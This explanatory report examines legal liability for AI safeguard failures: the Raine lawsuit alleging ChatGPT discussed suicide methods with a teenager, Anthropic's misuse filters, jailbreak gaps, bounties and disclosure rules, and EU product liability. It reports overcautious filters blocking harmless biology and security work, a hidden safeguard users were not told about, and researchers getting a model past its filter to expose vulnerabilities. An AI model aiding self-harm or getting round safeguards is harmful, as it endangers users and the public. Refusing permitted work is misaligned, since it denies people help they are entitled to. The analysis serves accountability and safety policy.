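Under separate reporting rules, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. When it corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk, it generally has to report this within 10 working days of starting. Hospitals can often keep using the device with a warning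 in the meantime. If the manufacturer breaks these rules or makes a significant change outside its plan without authorisation, the FDA can go to court to seize devices or stop their sale.

An approved plan does not usually protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. But most AI-based devices have reached the market because they were similar to an existing device, and patients can generally still sue over those. A plan may strengthen a negligence claim over such a device, because a manufacturer that left a known error in place could not blame the delay on the FDA if the plan already allowed the retraining that would have fixed it.

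## Chatbots: safeguards that miss users at risk of suicide

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal users could become less reliable in long conversations. No rule like those for cars and medical devices had required the company to report the weakness or repair it by a set date. On the day of that acknowledgment, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company's software flagged hundreds of his messages but never ended a conversation.

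### Detecting a risk and acting on it

The first safeguard is the chatbot's training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm, respond sympathetically and direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Separate classifiers check for replies that break these rules and block them, with stronger protection for minors.

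OpenAI has since added other safeguards. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's and receive safety alerts. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who can name someone for OpenAI to notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

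When Adam was using ChatGPT, OpenAI had no parental alerts. Its August statement described human review only for users planning to harm others. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Some users share that concern about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, complaining that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private chats.

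A safeguard can fail a suicidal user because the classifier gives a dangerous message a low score, or because the company does nothing useful after a correct score. Retraining the classifier or lowering its threshold may fix the first problem. The second needs a rule about what the company does next, which is usually much cheaper to change than the classifier.

The right threshold depends on that next step. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and about 9,985 who are not, so 88% of its flags would be wrong. Showing all of them a helpline number takes almost no effort. But if a person spent five minutes reviewing each flag, OpenAI would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers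 for the 900 million weekly users it had in February 2026. Human review and calls to parents need a higher threshold, or better evidence than one message.

### What the Raines allege

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help write a suicide note. No court has yet decided whether this account is accurate and complete.

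The lawyers say OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. On the night he died, he uploaded a photograph that showed what he was planning, and the system scored it 0%.

If these figures are right, the photograph was an ordinary false negative, while the messages were flagged but led to no effective action. The figures do not show that anyone at OpenAI saw the scores. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less. One such message would be a weak reason to alarm a family, but 20 in a week are much stronger evidence. Sending accounts with repeated flags to a human reviewer would have produced far fewer false alarms than reviewing every flag, without retraining the classifier. This is probably the family's best argument under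 Learned Hand's test.

Their lawyers rely more on a change in OpenAI's policy. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Under the Model Spec, the public rulebook that replaced them, ChatGPT was to encourage people in mental health conversations to seek support but "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that called for extra care. The lawyers argue that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged.

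A more sympathetic explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The new rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so much of what the lawyers describe would have broken them. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, which shows that OpenAI can build a firm refusal. But it is easier to recognise a request for a book than to tell a suicidal teenager from a novelist or a worried friend. ChatGPT could also keep talking to the user while refusing practical help with suicide and continuing to offer crisis contacts.

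### The weakness in long conversations

In its August statement, OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

OpenAI said in the statement that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, but gave no date. On 7 August 2025 the company published test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. It scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test was also harder in other ways, so conversation length does not explain the whole difference. OpenAI had separately admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise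 delusion or emotional dependency. The lawyers' claim that the company acknowledged no safety problems before the lawsuit is therefore too strong, but these disclosures came months after Adam's death.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results for an updated GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of its responses met the company's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The company deliberately chose hard cases, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so any single pass rate is less precise than it looks.

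Long conversations were still a problem in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. The company said that safe responses in long conversations about suicide had improved by 50%. It gave no starting rate, but a rate that rose by half cannot have started above 67%. The new test must have been much harder than the one behind the 95% figure, or measured something different. Either way, a high score on one set of conversations did not mean that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

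Most of these measurements come from OpenAI itself. An independent study by the research organisation RAND, covered by Fortune (2025), found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide. The study tested models that are now old and asked each question separately, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying users until February 2026, six months after publishing the 73.5% result. Many of these users were strongly attached to the model and objected when the company tried to remove it. OpenAI could have withdrawn it from teenagers much sooner and kept it for adults.

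### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse and unauthorised use (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

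OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous answers in between, so both sides' counts could be accurate, and the full record will matter.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation could take years. A related federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, is proceeding separately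 after a judge refused in April to pause it.

In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these actions with earlier state claims against Meta. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of *Raine* or set a trial date.

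### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability in California, a design is defective if either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use or the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The strict liability claim for failure to warn covers dangers that OpenAI knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time.

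Strict liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product. The best-known chatbot ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* notes that she let claims proceed against the company, its two founders and Google.

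The ruling was preliminary, and no jury heard the case before the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. California courts do not have to follow the ruling. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court rejected strict product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim over their design go ahead.

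Judge Conway's distinction would help some of the Raines' claims more than others. A missing age check, or a classifier whose flags trigger no action, is a design feature. The words ChatGPT wrote to Adam look more like expression, though the family can argue that the design produced them. If the California court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the family can still argue negligence, and the evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness would matter even more.

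### Causation, misuse and free speech

OpenAI's argument about Adam's history is serious, since the complaint itself quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law, the family only has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause. The practical help ChatGPT allegedly gave him in his last hours is better evidence of that than its general tone over several months.

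Courts have also been slow to hold one person liable for another's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty. The Raines can answer that they accuse ChatGPT of helping their son to die, as well as of failing to stop him. *Nally* is a stronger defence against their argument that OpenAI should have called for help than against their argument that it should have withheld dangerous answers.

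The misuse defence looks weaker. A producer generally has to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had trained its models to handle suicidal users since 2023, so it would struggle to argue that such a conversation was unforeseeable. If Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards, for instance by saying that he was writing a story, a jury might reduce the damages to reflect his share of the fault. It would have to judge from the transcripts how much he did so and whether ChatGPT suggested it.

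The free speech defense is harder to predict. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, holding that the First Amendment protected the song. Character.AI made a similar argument in *Garcia*, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge rejected it. She was only unprepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, so another court could still do so. Even then, a court could rule for the Raines without threatening songwriters, because ChatGPT was answering a boy who had told it what he intended, while a song is the same for every listener.

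### What an admission does to liability

OpenAI's August statement came four months after Adam died, so it could not have warned him. For his parents, it is mainly evidence of what the company knew, and they need other evidence, such as internal test results, to show that it knew before April 2025. Their lawyers use the admission to support the negligence claims but also call it a distraction, because they want the jury to blame a deliberate choice rather than a technical failure. The two arguments are compatible because a company can choose a risky policy and also know that the safeguard behind it is unreliable.

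In claims by people harmed after the statement, it shows that OpenAI already knew of the problem. It might also count as a warning, but probably not a good one, because few distressed teenagers or their parents read a company's blog. A warning inside the app after a long conversation would reach far more of them. But a warning doesn't usually excuse a design that the company could have made safer at reasonable cost.

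A company's later safety improvements can also be used as evidence against it. California bars such evidence as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the jury may therefore hear about its later parental alerts and safety summaries as evidence that a safer design was possible.

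As in content moderation, the threat of liability gives companies a reason not to measure or publish their errors. The Raines' lawyers, for example, quote the 73.5% result. But failing to test is a poor defence against a claim that the company could have known about a danger. OpenAI has kept publishing measurements since the lawsuit, though it mostly reports improvements and sometimes omits the starting rate. A candid admission probably raises a company's liability for past harm. It probably lowers liability for future harm only if the warning reaches users and a repair or interim measure follows. A duty to publish failure rates would remove much of the advantage of silence, because competitors would have to disclose theirs too.

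### California's laws and the federal inquiries

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with users, to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and operators must publish it. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

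From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count is a poor way to find a known error. OpenAI says Adam received more than 100 referrals, so his case would have made its safeguards look effective. The state would learn more from the share of high-risk conversations in which the chatbot later gave a dangerous answer.

California's AB 316, which also took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy for the harm. They can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the law would not block most of OpenAI's defence in *Raine*.

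The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The FTC has not announced any finding against them from this inquiry. Because the FTC polices deceptive claims, a company that advertises its safeguards while hiding a known weakness is at greater risk of FTC action than one that discloses the weakness.

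## AI misuse filters: blocked researchers and known gaps

Misuse filters are meant to stop chatbot users from getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so they protect other people rather than the user, as self-harm safeguards do. Most of the misuse filters' false positives affect biologists and security professionals, because a question about how a virus spreads or where a program is weak looks much the same whoever asks it.

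Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days its filters were known to err in two ways. They blocked almost all questions about biology, as the company intended, and they had a gap that led the US government to restrict the model three days after its release.

### How a filter differs from a refusal

Like ChatGPT's self-harm classifiers, a misuse filter is separate from the main model and its trained refusals, and it is usually much smaller. It scores the user's request, then the reply as the main model writes it. If either score is too high, the filter stops the reply or sends the request to a weaker model.

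The main model's own refusals can be a poor screen. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, measured how often Claude models refused to work on toxin sequences and harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences, and Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. Correcting these errors means retraining the main model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. A company can retrain a separate filter without changing the main model.

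Anthropic trains its filters, called constitutional classifiers, on examples generated from a written set of rules, or constitution, about what to block. In tests of the first version, published in January 2025, the filters cut the success rate of machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor. A very simple classifier, called a linear probe, checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

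p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where ψ is a list of numbers that the main model has already computed while processing the text, w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b. But every main model produces different internal numbers, so a new model needs a newly fitted probe.

In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Its computing costs were a fortieth of those of an intermediate design, which had cost about 50% more than the original. If the original added 23% to computing costs, the new system adds a little under 1%.

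### The gaps that remain

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues, all of whom work at Anthropic, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The outsiders found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older filters, two in 226,000 against the intermediate design, and five in 569,000 against an early two-stage version. These counts suggest an improvement but are too small to measure it precisely.

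In more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight test questions as fully as an unprotected model would. Experts using automated tools had found one for the early two-stage version. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also bans accounts and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

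### The people Fable 5 blocked

When a filter on Fable 5 fired, an older model answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Some users were blocked much more often than average. Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist at the Gates Foundation, said the filter fired at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!", according to The Register's article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In an outside test, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless exam questions. The filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and many of its questions were about biology or medicine, so its 36% error rate does not apply to ordinary use.

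Security professionals had similar complaints. According to The Context (2026), security veteran Matt Suiche said that merely asking for "secure code" made the system switch to the weaker model.

Anthropic had expected many of these errors. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company set the filter to block requests that were very likely harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. The company said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Silicon Canals quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

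In August the company rewrote the biology filter's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, these changes reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

The cyber filter improved in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a rule change that allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2,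 released in November, also has strong filters in both fields.

These percentages measure changes in how often the filters fire, not the share of blocks that are wrong. The 5% launch figure also cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% in the January paper, because one session can contain many exchanges and Fable's rules covered far more subjects.

Complaints continued into the autumn. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human DNA from patients' samples, a step that helps laboratories identify infections. An earlier Claude model and four models with downloadable weights answered it. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer says Claude found a flaw in his product that needed a one-line fix, but a filter then stopped the work. Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws and secure coding among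 the uses its cyber filter is not meant to block, so by the company's own rules this block looks like an error.

### What each remedy costs

Narrowing the safety margin is quick but lets more dangerous requests through. Retraining can lower both error rates, but it takes weeks of expert work and requires new tests against jailbreaks. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

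Fixing a gap in a filter can also make it flag more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filter and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Access resumed on 1 July.

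The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it provides little evidence of how many attacks the filter misses overall. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the new classifier prevented little harm while wrongly blocking coders more often.

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is a better interim measure than refusing it, because most people still get a useful answer, though this does not help someone who needs the stronger model.

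Verified access lets a company keep the filter strict for the public and relax it for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's ordinary models block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. The company aims to decide on an application or ask for more information within seven business days. Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

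The engineer objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention. The last objection is only partly right, since organisations that already have such an exemption for Anthropic's top models can keep it. The wait is a serious problem in an emergency, because a team responding to an attack in real time cannot wait a week for approval. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models hamper such teams.

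Biologists whose work is blocked have fewer options. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme in September. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", but the programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

Checking identities cannot reveal everyone's intentions. Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A programme that admitted anyone with a university post might have admitted some of these scientists.

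### A customer's claim over blocked research

If wrongful blocks waste a week of a biologist's work, the loss is purely financial, which is an obstacle to a negligence claim, as it is for most wrongly flagged people. The contract probably won't help much either, since such contracts usually exclude lost profits and cap damages. If a laboratory pays $200 a month and loses $30,000 of staff time, a cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $2,400, even if the contract allowed claims for lost staff time.

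The customer must also take reasonable steps to limit the loss. In bede.im's comparison, the cheapest full answer from a rival model cost five cents and took less than four minutes. A laboratory that could have used a rival model in this way would have little left to claim. Its claim would be stronger if only the blocked model could do the work.

If a court considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the developer would point to the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a wide safety margin costs users $10 million a month, and the attack it might prevent would cause $100 billion of harm. Under Learned Hand's test, the margin is justified if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than one in 10,000 each month. Nobody can measure so small a change, so a court would probably defer to the developer. But that argument doesn't justify a filter that blocks "hello", because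 blocking greetings does not make an attack less likely.

A customer has a better case if the company hid the restriction. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users were not notified when it was triggered. The system card mentioned the safeguard, which would help Anthropic defend against a claim of deception, though few customers read that document. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

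### A stranger's claim after an attack

Suppose a criminal uses a known gap in the filter to write ransomware, the ransomware disables a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. The family has suffered the kind of harm that courts take most seriously in negligence cases, but it has no contract with the AI company, and the criminal's deliberate attack caused the death.

The first dispute would be over duty. The company would say it merely failed to stop a criminal, and American law seldom requires anyone to stop one. The family would answer that the company created the danger by supplying a powerful tool. Courts have ruled both ways in terrorism cases. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the Third Circuit rejected a claim against companies whose fertiliser products terrorists had used to bomb the World Trade Center in 1993. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge in New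 York let victims on the ground sue airlines and security companies over careless passenger screening. He also allowed claims that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too weak.

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers looks more like the airline, because it handles every request, can refuse service, and has a filter meant to stop this crime. A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives up that control and looks more like the fertiliser maker, although releasing the model could itself be careless.

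A criminal's act can break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the victim's harm, but it usually does not if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A report of the gap would therefore help the family, because the company could then hardly call the crime unforeseeable. The family would still need to show what the company should have done in the time it had, such as blocking a wider range of requests, watching for the technique or suspending the riskiest functions.

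Factual causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family would have to show that the criminal used this model, that the gap gave him help he needed, and that a reasonable precaution would have stopped him. Chat records could show whether he used the model, but a company that promised not to retain them may have none. For the gap Amazon reported, Anthropic could argue that an attacker would have succeeded with another model.

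The company's own assessment might decide the second point. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0, so a high score would be close to an admission that the gap gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The company can also raise the score if it does not foresee a fix, which would show that it knew the danger would last.

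### Who must be told about a failure

Three sets of rules require reports of serious incidents, and two of them already apply.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
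| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

SB 53 also requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duty.

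The incident rules usually don't cover a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm. SB 53 covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its other categories mostly concern stolen model weights and models that escape control or deceive their developers. Even the hospital death would probably not qualify under SB 53, though it could in Europe, where an incident that leads to one death is serious enough.

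New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule that covered critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of disaster, but later amendments largely adopted California's definitions. The EU code comes closer to covering a gap that no one has exploited, because a company that signs it must update its risk report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

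In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might find a neglected gap, but the accord creates no legal duty to report one.

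Anthropic has separately promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. This promise covers more than SB 53 does, but the company decides which jailbreaks are significant. Neither the promise nor the state incident rules require Anthropic to tell its customers or the public.

### Disclosing a gap without teaching it

A bug bounty pays researchers to report gaps privately. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that a participant in an early programme found one jailbreak that worked broadly against the safeguards. Anthropic patched the flaw and paid the finder $25,000. Bounties attract skilled people cheaply, but the developer sets the terms and can often stop the finder from publishing.

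A confidential report to a government lets someone outside the company act. But in June 2026, a report about a gap that Anthropic considered minor was followed by a suspension of more than two weeks. Developers who expect that response to every report have a reason not to invite any. An agreed severity scale would help, provided that the developer is not the only one applying it.

Publishing a flaw after a delay puts pressure on a slow company, as it does with ordinary software, but it is riskier with AI misuse filters. A retrained filter, like Cylance's patched antivirus, may still miss a close variant, and the same technique may work on competitors' models. A safer public notice would give the date of the report, the type of misuse, the severity, the interim measures and whether a repair exists. The working prompts could go privately to other developers and government testers. An injured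 person could then use the notice as evidence of what the company knew, and it would not show attackers how to bypass the filter.

Even telling users that a filter has fired carries some risk. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it hid its safeguard on language-model research because people can probe visible ones. The company now accepts that users should know when the model has switched. It can tell them without revealing the score or the exact rule, which would be more useful to an attacker.

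SB 53 takes a similar approach to the safety documents that large developers must publish. Developers may redact details to protect public safety, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

### Safe harbours for researchers and developers

Testing a filter usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so a researcher who finds a gap may lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules.

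The main objection is that attackers would also claim to be researchers. Protecting accounts is the riskier promise because it gives impostors more time to try. Independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, but this brings back the delays and identity checks of verified access. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

Other proposals would protect developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law, would have given developers certified by independent bodies a defence against some injury claims. Supporters argue that this rewards companies for meeting a clear standard. But a certificate describes the system as it was when inspected, and a gap may be discovered a week later. If the defence still applied, the company would have less reason to fix the gap, and the victim would bear the loss.

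A narrower protection could cover only the act of reporting. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but people they injured can still sue them. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from punishing a developer for a gap it promptly reported, while leaving victims free to sue over what the developer did after reporting it. Regulators would have to make an exception for developers that repeatedly report the same gap and never repair it.

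## European product liability rules applied to a safety filter

In much of Europe, a person whom an AI filter failed to protect will soon have to prove less than an American would. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people its defective software injures, even if it took all reasonable care. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

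The new rules cover products that companies release or first use on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive continued only for products released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

A directive binds companies in a member state only after that state passes its own law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, but that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other countries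 may have finished since August. Where a country is late, an injured person mostly has to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Products, manufacturers and covered harm

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a phone or on the company's own servers, and whether or not the user pays. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too, but that argument is weaker for a filter, because the complaint is that the software failed to act.

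A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. A bank that builds a fraud filter only for itself can therefore be a manufacturer in Europe, whereas American product liability usually requires a sale. A deployer that uses another company's filter is not a manufacturer unless it puts its own name on the filter or substantially modifies it. If a chatbot company buys a filter that makes its chatbot defective, the injured person can claim the whole loss from either company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or authorised representative is also liable.

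The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data not used for work. A claimant can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The rule on data might help a European family if a company deleted all their photographs after wrongly flagging one of them. But the claim could be small, because family photographs have little market value.

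### How a court would judge a filter

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" (the directive's example is a smoke alarm), they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

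Not every missed message is a defect. Few people expect software that interprets language to be as reliable as a smoke alarm. A chatbot company might also argue that its product is the whole chatbot, whose purpose is to answer questions. This argument would help little, because the list of circumstances a court can consider is open-ended and could still include the filter's failure.

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The court must also make certain presumptions, all of which the company can rebut:

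| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence it was required to |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely |

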